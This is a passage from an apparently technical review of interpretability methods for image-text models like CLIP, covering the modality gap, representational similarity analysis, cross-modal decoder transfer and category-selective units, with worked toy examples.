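| Mixed modalities, ratio 0.01 | 0.12 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 54.0 |
| Mixed modalities, ratio 0.50 | 0.05 | 28.9 | 27.8 | 46.3 |
| Extra alignment terms | 0.12 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 43.6 |
| High temperature | 0.02 | 70.5 | 67.4 | 15.5 |

Two of these methods produced the same gap of 0.12, but one gave more than three times the decoding score of the other for images, so the size of the gap doesn't determine how well a decoder can find categories. A high temperature gave the best object decoding but by far the worst ImageNet accuracy, possibly because it favours broad groups at the expense of the fine distinctions that ImageNet requires. The low decoding scores under the standard loss probably understate what CLIP represents, since the same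 model chose correctly among 1,000 class names more than half the time.

### Accuracy and robustness

In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) closed the gap in an existing CLIP model by shifting the embeddings of images and class names towards each other, then rescaling each embedding to length 1. Small shifts improved accuracy slightly. When the shifts were large enough for the average image and class-name embeddings to meet before rescaling, accuracy fell by an average of 15.1 percentage points across ten image datasets. A larger CLIP model lost 10.5 points. CLIPRefine, a method that retrains the model, reduced the gap without a comparable loss.

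The losses occurred because class names aren't all at the same position along the direction of the gap. Shifting them all by the same vector increased some names' similarity to every photograph, and the model then predicted those names too often. At the worst setting, five classes in each dataset accounted for an average of 67% of the newly wrong answers. The direction of the gap therefore contains some information about what things are as well as about modality.

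Chowers and colleagues avoided this problem by removing from the gap vector every direction in which the texts differ from one another. Shifting the texts along the remaining vector changes their distances to any given image by the same amount, so the nearest text stays the same. As expected, accuracy did not change in their experiments. Robustness, the proportion of images that keep the same nearest text after random noise disturbs the text embeddings, increased in every model they tested. But this method can close little of the gap if most of it lies in directions where the texts differ.

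These results are compatible with those of Sato and colleagues, because the two teams moved the embeddings in different directions. They also fit Schrodi and colleagues' conclusion that other factors usually affect performance more than the gap does. One such factor is encoder size. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 30 combinations of image and text encoders and found that larger text encoders left images further from their captions, which they attribute to overfitting. A difference in image-text distance between two models may therefore come from how their designers divided the parameters between the two encoders.

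### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis uses the distances between all pairs of stimuli, so it can measure category and modality together. It has four steps:

1. Put every stimulus through the network and record its embedding at one layer.
2. Calculate the distance between every pair of embeddings and enter the results in a dissimilarity matrix. For 100 stimuli there are 4,950 different pairs.
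3. Build a model matrix for each hypothesis. The category model has 0 for two stimuli of the same category and 1 for two of different categories. The modality model does the same for modality.
4. Measure how well each model matrix matches the network's matrix, usually by correlating their entries.

The pairwise distances aren't independent, since each stimulus appears in many pairs, so an ordinary significance test for a correlation doesn't apply. Shuffling the category labels of whole concepts gives a fairer test.

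Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that the matrix stays the same if one reorders the units or rotates the whole set of embeddings. Researchers can therefore compare networks, or a network and a brain, without knowing which units correspond. For the same reason, the matrix contains no information about single units. Rotating Case A by 45 degrees in its first two dimensions would make both units respond to a mixture of category and modality without changing any distance.

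The four stimuli from the previous section show what can go wrong. These are their squared distances, with the values of the two models:

| Pair | Category model | Modality model | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of dog, photograph of hammer | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Word "dog", word "hammer" | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Photograph of dog, word "dog" | 0 | 1 | 36 | 38 |
| Photograph of hammer, word "hammer" | 0 | 1 | 36 | 38 |
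| Photograph of dog, word "hammer" | 1 | 1 | 40 | 38 |
| Photograph of hammer, word "dog" | 1 | 1 | 40 | 38 |

In Case A, one unit encodes category perfectly in both modalities, but the distances correlate at −0.41 with the category model and at 0.99 with the modality model. From these correlations alone, a researcher would conclude that the layer contains no information about category.

The correlation is negative for two reasons. The gap is so large that it dominates the distances, and the two models are correlated with each other at −0.5 because no two stimuli in a set this small share both category and modality. A larger set removes only the second problem. If 25 animals all had the dog's embeddings and 25 tools all had the hammer's, the two models would be almost uncorrelated, but the category model would still correlate with the distances at only 0.10.

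Regression handles this better because it estimates the contributions of both models at once. In Case A, it gives category a weight of 4 and modality a weight of 36, and these weights reproduce all six distances exactly (the last two are 4 + 36 = 40). Regression therefore recovers a small but consistent category effect that the correlation missed.

Regression alone still can't establish that pictures and words share a representation of category. In a 50-concept version of Case B, where photographs and words use unrelated directions, it would give category a weight of about 2. This is because animals and tools lie apart within each modality, and the regression averages that difference with the lack of any difference across modalities.

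### Comparing photographs only with words

One can test for a shared representation using only the distances between modalities. In Case A, the squared distance between a photograph and a word is 36 if their categories match and 40 if they don't. In Case B, it is 38 whether or not they match. The difference, 4 in Case A and 0 in Case B, equals category minus interaction in the variance split.

The gap doesn't affect this difference, because it adds 36 to every cross-modal distance in both cases and the subtraction removes it. Shifting the two modalities of Case A together would change the distances to 0 and 4, which still differ by 4. The gap cancels exactly only for squared distances. With ordinary distances, the figures in Case A are 6.0 and 6.3, a difference of 0.3, but closing the gap would change them to 0 and 2. A larger gap would therefore make category look less important under ordinary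 distances, even if the categories hadn't changed.

With a full set of concepts, the researcher should also leave out matching pairs, such as the photograph of the dog and the word "dog". The score is then the mean squared distance for pairs from different categories minus the mean for pairs from the same category. A positive score is evidence of a shared direction for category, but it doesn't show how much of the total distance is due to category, so it is best reported alongside the shares of variance.

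### Centring each modality

A common alternative is to centre the embeddings by subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each text embedding. This removes the gap completely. In Case A, the six squared distances become 4, 4, 0, 0, 4 and 4, and their correlation with the category model rises from −0.41 to 1.

In Case B, they become 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the category model correlates at 0.5. Centring produces this correlation even though photographs and words share no category direction in this layer. The comparison restricted to photographs and words still correctly shows no shared category structure, since all four cross-modal distances are equal.

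Centring also requires a balanced set. In an unbalanced set, the two modality averages also differ because of category, so subtracting them removes part of the category difference.

Sato and colleagues tested how centring the embeddings affects CLIP's accuracy. When they shifted the modalities by different amounts and then centred the embeddings, accuracy varied by only 0.2 points on average across the shifts, compared with 18.5 points without centring. But centring also changed the accuracy of the original model, with effects ranging from a loss of 4.2 points on a set of flower photographs to a gain of 4.1 on a set of satellite images. The gain on the satellite images was 15.3 points when the class names were worded more generically. Results from centred embeddings can therefore depend on the stimuli and the wording, so a study should report the distances both before and after centring.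 Researchers can also close the gap between modalities by removing features that respond to only one of them, but this raises separate problems.

### When similarity scores mislead

A high similarity score can arise from the stimuli instead of the network. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović and colleagues (2022) demonstrated what they call a mimic effect, in which two systems that respond to entirely different properties of the stimuli can have similar dissimilarity matrices if those properties vary together. They also found that the score for the same pair of systems could change with the choice of stimuli.

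If the animals and tools in a crossed set still differ after matching in properties such as word length, word frequency or raw pixels, the researcher can add a model matrix for each property to the regression and check whether category still has a positive weight. This controls only for confounds the researcher has measured.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) has related weaknesses. It takes two representations of the same stimuli, calculates the similarity between every pair of stimuli in each, and scores how well the two sets of similarities agree, from 0 to 1. Davari and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that moving a subset of the embeddings can change the score greatly even when the classes remain just as easy to separate. They could also deliberately change the score while barely changing the network's behaviour.

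The modality gap is a displacement of this type, because it moves half the stimuli away from the other half. Standard linear centred kernel alignment between Case A and Case B is 0.997, although only Case A has a shared direction for category. The method centres the data by subtracting one average over all the stimuli, which leaves the gap in place. Centring each modality separately reduces the score to 0.71. When two networks both have a large gap, a near-perfect score may mean only that both separate images from text.

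Researchers can also compare the two modalities indirectly, by correlating the dissimilarity matrix for photographs with the matrix for words. This is useful for CLIP's separate encoders, whose coordinates don't correspond. But agreement between the matrices shows only that the two arrangements have a similar shape, which is true even in Case B.

### Object dimensions in language and multimodal models

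In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) studied the arrangement of concepts on a much larger scale. They used the 1,854 objects of the THINGS collection and a psychology task in which the participant picks the odd one out of three. Two objects count as similar if a model often keeps them together and rejects the third. From 4.7 million such choices, they derived 66 dimensions for a language model and for a multimodal model. Many dimensions were easy to interpret, and the objects clustered by meaning much as they do when people perform the task.

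This is good evidence that both models judge objects partly by category, but the study doesn't cross category with input modality. The language model received the objects as text and the multimodal model received them as pictures, so a difference between the two sets of dimensions could come from the modality or from the models themselves. No trial asked a model to compare a picture with a word, so the results lack the cross-modal distances that distinguish Case A from Case B. The choices are also outputs, which may not show how a model's embeddings are organised. A model could group a photograph of a dog with one of a horse when asked to compare them, even if its embeddings at most layers were organised mainly by modality.

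## Training a decoder on one modality and testing it on another

A decoder can compare pictures with words, which the odd-one-out task did not do. A researcher trains it to tell animals from tools using only photographs, then tests it on written words. Its accuracy on the words is the cross-modal transfer. If it still works, the network must separate the two categories along a similar direction for photographs and words. Neuroscientists call this method cross-classification, and *Multivariate cross-classification* (2015) reviews its use as a test of whether patterns of brain activity are abstract.

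### Procedure

A linear decoder multiplies each coordinate of an embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

A positive score means "animal" and a negative score means "tool". Training finds the weights and the constant *b* that best separate the labelled examples. With 25 animals and 25 tools, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Set aside five animals and five tools for testing and use the other 40 concepts for training.
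2. Centre each modality, using the average of its training embeddings.
3. Train the decoder on the training photographs. Test it on photographs of the ten new concepts, then on their names.
4. Do the same in reverse, training on words and testing on photographs.
5. Train a second decoder to tell photographs from words. This one needs the original embeddings, because step 2 removes most of the difference it relies on.
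6. Repeat with other held-out concepts.

Holding out whole concepts from training stops the decoder from succeeding just by linking each photograph to its name. For example, the word "horse" is a fair test only if the training set contained no photographs of horses.

### What transfer shows in Cases A and B

After step 2, the photographs in Cases A and B have the same embeddings, (0, 1, 0) for the dog and (0, −1, 0) for the hammer. The trained decoder therefore has weights of (0, 1, 0) in both cases. In Case A the words have the same embeddings as the photographs, so the decoder classifies them correctly. In Case B the words are at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Both get a score of 0, and the decoder can only guess. These are the accuracies for larger sets of concepts built the same way, with a little random variation:

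| Decoder | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Category, photographs to photographs | 100% | 100% |
| Category, words to words | 100% | 100% |
| Category, photographs to words | 100% | 50% |
| Category, words to photographs | 100% | 50% |
| Category, trained and tested on both together | 100% | 100% |
| Modality | 100% | 100% |

A decoder trained on photographs and words together succeeds even in Case B because it can give weight to both units, so its success is not evidence of a shared direction.

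The score for the word "dog" in this example is *p*·*t*, the same product that determined whether category exceeded interaction in the variance split. Transfer therefore tests for the same thing as the comparison of distances between photographs and words. Transfer has an advantage in real embeddings, which have hundreds of noisy dimensions, because training can give more weight to the reliable ones. Accuracy well below 50% would mean that the two modalities represent the category in opposite directions.

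The accuracies of the category and modality decoders don't show which factor is more important. Both decoders are 100% accurate in Case A, even though modality accounts for 90% of the variance and category for 10%.

### How an offset can make transfer fail

In Case A, transfer would work even without subtracting the averages, because the gap lies entirely on unit 1 and the decoder gives that unit zero weight. A small change can break this. Suppose the photograph of the dog is at (3.2, 1, 0) and the hammer at (2.8, −1, 0), so animals score slightly higher on unit 1. The decoder now has weights of (0.2, 1, 0) and a constant of −0.6, and still classifies both photographs correctly. But the word "dog", at (−3, 1, 0), gets −0.6 + 1 − 0.6 = −0.2, and "hammer" gets −2.2. Both scores are negative, so the decoder labels both words as tools.

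Accuracy is 50%, as in Case B, but here it is because every word gets the same label. The individual scores would show that "dog" still scores higher than "hammer", and centring each modality would fix the labelling.

In *Cross-modal searchlight classification*, Nastase, Halchenko and colleagues (2016) warn that normalising both modalities together can make the difference between them overwhelm the information they share, so any normalisation across stimuli should be done within each modality. Their data were brain scans of 26 people who heard or saw sequences of varying predictability. Normalising within each modality lowered transfer accuracy overall but raised the number of small brain regions with significant transfer from 6,034 to 6,721. Transfer, like distances, is therefore worth reporting both with and without centring.

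### Why the two directions can differ

Training on photographs and testing on words may give a different accuracy from the reverse, possibly because the photographs contain extra information. Suppose unit 2 distinguishes animals from tools in both modalities, and unit 3 also responds to a strong difference in their shapes, but only in photographs. A decoder trained on photographs will rely mainly on unit 3, which is only noise for words, whereas a decoder trained on words will rely on unit 2, which works for both.

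A difference in noise alone can make a decoder transfer better in one direction than the other. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated two sets of brain scans with the same underlying patterns but different amounts of noise. Transfer was better when they trained on the noisier set and tested on the cleaner one, by more than 10 percentage points when the difference in noise was large. They explain that many boundaries can separate clean data, and the one the decoder learns may do badly on noisy data. *The Temporal Evolution of Modality-Independent Representations of Conceptual Categories* explains an asymmetry between time points by assuming the opposite, that decoders transfer better from clean data to noisy data. An asymmetry is therefore weak evidence about how a network represents concepts unless the researcher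 has matched the noise, for example by averaging several photographs of each concept.

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck recommend reporting both directions but basing the conclusion on the better one. That is reasonable if the researcher predicted which direction would do better. If the researcher chooses after seeing the results, there are two opportunities to get a positive result by chance, and the significance test should allow for this.

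### Brain recordings of pictures and words

The animal and tool experiment in *The Temporal Evolution of Modality-Independent Representations of Conceptual Categories* is a good template for research on neural networks. Its 24 volunteers named each concept ten times from a picture and ten times from a written word. At five-millisecond intervals in the recordings of the brain's magnetic signals, the researchers trained a decoder on one modality to tell animals from tools, a task where guessing would score 50%. They then tested each decoder at every time point in the other modality, because the brain might reach the same representation sooner from a picture than from a word.

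| Training → test | Peak accuracy | Start of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures → pictures | 81% | 75 ms |
| Words → words | 62% | 95 ms |
| Pictures → words | 57% | about 150 ms |
| Words → pictures | 57% | about 150 ms |

For a short time before 150 milliseconds, the decoders could identify the category within each modality but not across them, as in Case B. The researchers conclude that the earliest representations are specific to each modality. However, the signal from words was weak, so the experiment may have failed to detect some early transfer. Later, activity 150 to 400 milliseconds after a word matched activity 300 to 550 milliseconds after a picture.

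Transfer accuracy of 57% is low, but the word data limit it to about 62%. A bigger concern is that the decoders were trained and tested on the same 50 concepts, so they could have succeeded by linking each picture to its name. The researchers tried to address this by averaging the signals from random groups of ten animals or ten tools, and got similar results. But averaging only mixes the concepts, and the same animals still contributed to both training and testing. Animals and tools also appeared in separate blocks, with pictures and words mixed within each block. Volunteers in an animal block could expect another animal, and this expectation might have transferred between pictures and words too. Networks that process each stimulus separately don't form such expectations.

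In *MEG Evidence That Modality-Independent Conceptual Representations Encode Visual but Not Lexical Representations*, Dirani and Pylkkänen (2023) trained decoders to identify 16 individual concepts to find out what pictures and words share. Each concept appeared 40 times as a picture and 40 times as a word. Decoders trained on words worked on pictures from about 250 milliseconds, but decoders trained on pictures failed on words. Dirani and Pylkkänen suggest that the picture-trained decoders relied on visual details that words don't evoke.

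They then compared the distances between the successful decoders' internal representations of the 16 concepts with five other sets of distances. The decoders' distances correlated with those based on properties that people list for each concept ("has wings") and on ratings of visual experience. They did not correlate significantly with those based on auditory ratings, word frequency or an image classifier's embeddings of the actual pictures. The shared representation therefore seems to include general visual information about a concept, but not a memory of the particular picture. The evidence against a contribution from language is weaker, since word frequency is only one property of a word.

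Volunteers in this experiment pressed one button for animate things and another for inanimate things, whether they saw a picture or a word, so the judgement and the finger movement could both have helped the decoders. The earlier experiment used naming to avoid this. Dirani and Pylkkänen also acknowledge that a word might activate a visual representation, or a picture its name, without the two modalities sharing any representation of the concept.

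### Decoding properties from images and text

Oneata and colleagues tested property type as well as input modality. They combined the photographs and concepts of THINGS with 278 properties from the McRae norms, a collection of what people write when asked to describe a concept. The properties were of ten types, such as colour ("is green"), function ("is eaten") and taxonomy ("is a mammal"). People tend to leave out less obvious properties, so the researchers used GPT-4o to label whether each property applied to each of the 1,854 concepts. This raised the number of concepts labelled as tasting good from 28 to 335.

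For each property, one linear decoder was trained on each model's embeddings and tested on new concepts. The scores below are F1 scores minus the score expected from guessing. F1 combines the share of the decoder's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Model | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | images | 15.4 |
| ViT-MAE (trained on images only) | images | 35.6 |
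| Swin-V2 (trained on images only) | images | 47.0 |
| CLIP | images | 48.4 |
| SigLIP (trained on images and captions) | images | 50.1 |
| GloVe (fixed word embeddings) | text | 39.1 |
| CLIP | text | 43.0 |
| DeBERTa v3 | text | 45.5 |
| Gemma | text | 49.8 |

The best image and text models performed almost equally well. Image encoders, especially those trained with captions, generally matched or beat language models even on functional and encyclopaedic properties, so property types aren't specific to one input modality. On a second dataset, which contains people's ratings of sensory, motor and emotional associations, Gemma and DeBERTa did slightly better than any image encoder.

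For some properties, the decoders may have learned to detect an object's category or setting instead of the property itself. Things that taste good are mostly food, so a decoder that recognises food would get a high score for "tastes good". In every model, properties were easier to decode the more closely they coincided with a single broad category, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.59 for the trained models and 0.34 for the untrained one. Image models also labelled a tablecloth as having four legs, probably because tablecloths appear on tables.

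The method of extracting text embeddings also affects the score. Gemma scored 49.8 with Oneata and colleagues' best method but only 18.8 when they used the initial embedding of the word alone, a larger difference than between any two trained models in the study. The wording of the sentences mattered much less. Telling GPT-4o to avoid mentioning a concept's properties lowered the score by 0.6 points.

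None of these decoders was trained on one modality and tested on the other. Case B would also produce equal scores for images and text, so equal scores don't show that the two share any directions. Training on images doesn't necessarily make a model's representation of text more visual. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) gave models code that draws shapes and trained decoders to predict how many rectangles or trapeziums the code would draw. The text embeddings of vision-language models contained no more visual structure than those of text-only models.

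### Transfer by layer

*Reading Between the Layers* found transfer only in CLIP's deepest layers. The experiment used photographs of 143 kinds of object and pictures of their written names. Accuracy rose steeply from 40% of the way through the image encoder for photographs and from 60% for written words, but transfer between them began to increase noticeably only after 90%. Decoders for the meaning of written words, including one that sorted them into ten categories such as animals and tools, also did best near the end. The experiment used this category decoder only on words. Applying it to photographs would test the category hypothesis more directly than identifying individual objects does.

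DINO and MAE, two types of image encoder trained without captions, showed almost no transfer at a similar size, although their embeddings distinguished both the photographs and the written words well. An offset between photographs and pictures of text probably doesn't fully explain this, because matching each photograph to the nearest name, which an offset affects much less, also stayed near chance. However, a DINO model with seven times as many parameters, trained on four times as many images, showed clear transfer in its deep layers. Transfer therefore doesn't require captions, perhaps because web images often contain writing near the thing it names.

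*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) seems to contradict this late appearance. The method starts with a word such as "Jupiter" and generates an image whose representation at a chosen layer of a Gemma model matches that of the word. For many concepts, the image generated for layer 1 already looked like the concept. But this Gemma model has a vision encoder, so an image passes through an entire network before it reaches layer 1. The two results are compatible if the vision encoder does most of the processing needed to match images to words. It is also easier to generate an image that matches a word than to show that ordinary photographs match it.

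Decoders transfer between image and text embeddings at CLIP's output well enough to have practical uses. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) trains an image classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, then continues training it on text embeddings in place of images.

### When the decoder learns the labels itself

With few concepts, even a linear decoder can memorise the labels. If embeddings have 49 or more dimensions, a linear decoder can almost always separate 50 of them perfectly, whatever their labels. High accuracy on the training concepts therefore doesn't show that the embeddings are organised by those labels. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give a similar warning about brain recordings. A decoder could tell one picture of a cat from one of a dog using signals from the retina, even though the retina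 doesn't separate cats from dogs in general.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained decoders to predict parts of speech from a language model's embeddings, then trained the same decoders on a control task in which every word had a random label. A decoder's selectivity is the difference:

selectivity = accuracy with true labels − accuracy with random labels

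Linear decoders were more selective than small neural-network decoders with similar accuracy. In the language model ELMo, decoders trained on the first layer were slightly more accurate than those trained on the second, but those trained on the second were much more selective.

A control for the crossed design would randomly assign each concept one of two labels, shared by its photographs and its name. If a decoder trained on the photographs can predict these labels from the names of the same concepts, it is matching individual concepts across modalities rather than categories. This control would have been useful in the animal and tool experiment. Random labels cannot be predicted for concepts absent from training, so accuracy on those concepts should stay at 50%. Holding out concepts therefore already removes this kind of memorisation.

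*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on the grounds that the best strategy for them is pure memorisation, which makes them unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a decoder that scored 74% on random labels and so looked unselective, although it had been the most selective in other tests. Low selectivity can therefore reflect what the embeddings contain as well as what the decoder can memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the embeddings, which takes into account the effort needed to extract the labels.

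### What failed or successful transfer means

Failed transfer doesn't prove that the modalities have unrelated representations. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a classifier trained on embeddings of news photographs could classify the text of news articles after the text embeddings were translated into the image encoder's space. The image and text encoders had been trained separately. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) predicted vision models' embeddings from those of language models, and the reverse, with more success in the middle and later layers.

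A translation that swaps units 2 and 3 for word inputs would also make transfer perfect in Case B. Whether this counts as a shared representation depends on the claim. The two modalities arrange the concepts in the same way, but a later layer would need separate weights to read the category from each. Success after translation therefore supports a weaker conclusion than success after centring alone.

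Successful transfer shows that category information is present in a similar form in both modalities, but the network's answer may not depend on that information, as Ogata and Nakashima's noise experiment illustrated. Testing whether the network uses a shared representation requires an intervention, such as swapping activations between modalities.

A decoder's weights don't show which units represent the category. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give an example in which one brain signal contains category information plus noise, and a second contains only noise that is correlated with the noise in the first. The best decoder gives the second signal a large negative weight, because subtracting it cancels the noise. So a unit with a large weight may not respond to animals or tools at all, and finding the units that do requires measuring each unit's responses separately.

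## Finding units that prefer a category or a modality

Because a decoder's weights can mislead, researchers who want to know which units distinguish animals from tools measure each unit's responses directly. They borrow the method from brain imaging, where neuroscientists use a localizer, a fixed set of stimuli from a few categories, to find regions, such as the fusiform face area, that respond more to one category than to others. Researchers use the same stimuli to find units in a network with such preferences.

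### The localizer procedure

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, applied a standard brain localizer to image networks. To find face-selective units, they took these steps:

1. Show the network 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled images, and record every unit's responses.
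2. Compare each unit's responses to faces with its responses to every other category in turn, using a t-test.
3. Keep the units for which *t* exceeds 7 in all these comparisons.
4. Show new images from a different collection, with 80 each of faces, bodies, scenes and objects, and check that the chosen units still prefer faces.

The statistic in step 2 is

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) ÷ √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

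where *m* is a unit's average response to a category, *s* is the standard deviation of those responses and *n* is the number of images. With 288 images per category and equal spreads, *t* is 12 times the difference in standard deviations, so a threshold of 7 requires a difference of 0.58 standard deviations and a threshold of 3 requires 0.25. With only 25 animals and 25 tools, a threshold of 7 would require nearly two standard deviations. Thresholds are therefore not comparable between studies with different numbers of images, and it helps to report the difference in standard deviations as well. Many papers call this a selectivity index or *d*′.

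Comparing a category with each of the others separately is a stricter test than comparing it with their average. Suppose a unit's response is 1 to tools, bottles and vehicles, and 0 to faces, bodies and hands. Its average response to the categories other than tools is 0.4, so it seems to prefer tools. Comparing tools directly with bottles would show no preference.

New images are necessary because some units in a large layer will pass by luck. If 10,000 units had no preference, about 14 would still exceed a *t* of 3 for faces over one other category. Their apparent preference would disappear on new images. Some papers skip the threshold and take the top 1% or the top 50 units, but this always yields a set of "selective" units, however weak their preferences are.

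### Testing each modality separately

In a crossed design, the localizer should run once on photographs and once on words. Most studies of selective units omit this step, usually because they use only images. Pooling the two modalities is no substitute, as four invented units show:

| Unit | Animal photographs | Tool photographs | Animal names | Tool names | Pooled preference for animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
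| A | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Units A and B get the same pooled score, but only A prefers animals in both modalities. Unit B responds only to photographs of animals. Unit C prefers animals in one modality and tools in the other, so its preferences cancel out in the pooled score. Unit D prefers photographs regardless of category. Comparing animals with tools within each modality distinguishes all four units, and a general difference in activity between photographs and words doesn't affect the comparison.

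Some units will prefer animals in both modalities by chance. If 200 of a layer's 4,000 units prefer animals in photographs and 200 prefer them in words, about 10 units should appear in both groups even if the preferences are unrelated. An overlap of 80 would be good evidence of shared category units, provided the words name different concepts from those in the photographs. Otherwise, a unit that responds only to dogs could count as an animal unit in both modalities.

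Testing words also helps rule out visual explanations. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) fitted a grid of 400 units to the responses of a late layer of AlexNet, so that neighbouring units had similar preferences. Large areas of the grid preferred animals and others preferred objects, but this pattern was absent with an untrained AlexNet. They then tested distorted pictures that keep the texture and coarse form of the originals but are unrecognisable to people. The map of preferences for these pictures correlated at 0.93 with the map for the originals. A unit that prefers photographs of animals may therefore be responding to texture and rough shape.

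### Multimodal neurons

The best-known units of this kind are in CLIP's image encoder. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found units that respond to one concept in several forms, including one that responds to both images of Spider-Man and images of the word "spider". Because the encoder takes only images as input, this unit generalises across two kinds of image rather than across image and text. Its concept is also narrower than a category such as animals.

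*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) comes closer to testing across modalities, because it examines a transformer trained only on text and then given images. Some of its units responded to particular content in the images, and changing their activity could remove the matching concept from the model's caption. This suggests that units formed by training on text can also be used for images. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* extends the search to audio recordings and their descriptions. All of these studies start from individual concepts, so a further step would be to test whether the same units respond to other members of the category in both modalities.

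### Selective units before and after training

Dipani and Ratan Murty ran their localizer on 35 or 36 trained image networks of many designs (their paper gives both counts). Every network had units selective for faces, bodies and scenes, and these units kept their preferences on the new images. They also tested 20 untrained networks, using four designs with five sets of random weights each. None met the criterion across all three categories, and several had no units above the threshold.

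This seems to contradict *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021), which reported that face-selective units appear without any training. The researchers gave AlexNet random weights 100 times and showed it 200 images from each of six classes: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to every other class. They also found units selective for 39 of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet.

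Much of the disagreement over whether untrained networks contain selective units comes from the threshold for calling a unit selective. Baek and colleagues required P < 0.001 for each unit and did not correct for the number of units. With 200 images per class, a unit can pass that test with a preference of about a third of a standard deviation, compared with 0.58 in Dipani and Ratan Murty's newer study. When Dipani and Ratan Murty lowered their threshold to a *t* of 3, they also found selective units in untrained networks.

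Even with the lower threshold, chance doesn't explain all 250 units. If no unit had any preference, only about 22 would favour faces over one other class by chance, and fewer would favour faces over all five. Random filters respond differently to different images. Baek and colleagues found that untrained networks had more selective units for classes whose images formed tighter clusters in the layer (a correlation of 0.59), which they attribute to simple, distinctive shapes. So an untrained unit can have a real but weak preference for the typical layout of a face.

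It is less clear whether such preferences generalise to new images. Baek and colleagues tried four sets of new faces, and the units preferred all of them to non-face images. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that the weak preferences of untrained units did not consistently carry over to new images. The results may differ because Dipani and Ratan Murty used new images for every category, while Baek and colleagues describe new sets only for faces. A unit that responds to any pale oval with dark patches would respond to almost any new face, but it would fail a test in which some of the new objects had a similar pattern.

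For the crossed design, this means testing the untrained copies with the same threshold and new stimuli as the trained network. Counting selective units is not enough. Baek and colleagues found that AlexNet had fewer face-selective units after training on ImageNet with added faces, but the remaining ones were more selective.

### When the localizer determines the result

Dipani and Ratan Murty repeated their search with a second localizer made of frames from colour videos. They measured the overlap as the number of units that both localizers selected, divided by the number that either selected. If each localizer selected 100 units and 40 were the same, the overlap would be 40 ÷ 160, or 25%. As a baseline, they split one localizer's images in half and compared the units that the two halves selected. The overlap between localizers was significantly lower than this baseline, and the researchers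 conclude that different localizers identify very different subsets of units. A study of animals and tools should therefore repeat its search with a second, independent set of photographs before calling any units "animal units".

They also compared the selected units with the brains of eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs. Average responses in the regions for faces, bodies and scenes were almost identical from person to person, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.01 after correction for noise (which can push a value slightly above 1). Even in the best network, the correlation between its units and the matching brain region was 0.25 to 0.32 lower. For dissimilarity matrices, the shortfall was 0.43 to 0.75.

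Some of the differences from the brain show what the units were responding to. Face-selective units distinguished human faces from animal faces more sharply than the fusiform face area did, and body-selective units depended heavily on whether the limbs were visible. Calling a unit "face-selective" therefore doesn't specify which property of faces it detects. The network may still represent categories despite these differences, because it doesn't have to represent them as the brain does.

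The selected units also contained only part of the relevant information. Dipani and Ratan Murty used a layer of each network to predict responses in the brain regions. Removing the category-selective units changed the predictions little, while using only those units made them much worse. This test concerns the brain's responses, not the network's own decisions, but it suggests that information about a category extends well beyond the units that prefer it. Some researchers therefore look for directions that combine many units, for example with sparse autoencoders.

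### Tool units that respond to any object

If the localizer contains only animals and tools, a unit that seems to prefer tools may prefer inanimate things in general. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a topographic network. Units in this type of network have fixed positions on a simulated sheet of cortex, and training encourages neighbours to respond alike. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, hands, tools, other objects that people can hold (such as bottles) and larger objects (such as vehicles). They examined the 50 most selective units for each category in five versions of the network with different random starting weights.

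The face, body and hand units clearly preferred their own category. The tool units preferred tools to body parts but responded about equally to the other two kinds of object. This is partly because the researchers had matched the three kinds of object for shape and orientation. A unit that recognises tools by their long, thin outline would also respond to other objects with the same outline.

A second measure was how often units selective for two categories occurred together on the sheet, from 0 (never) through 0.5 (no relation) to 1 (always). It averaged 0.68 among the three kinds of body part, 0.74 among the three kinds of object and 0.51 between body parts and objects. The network therefore mainly separated animate things from inanimate ones.

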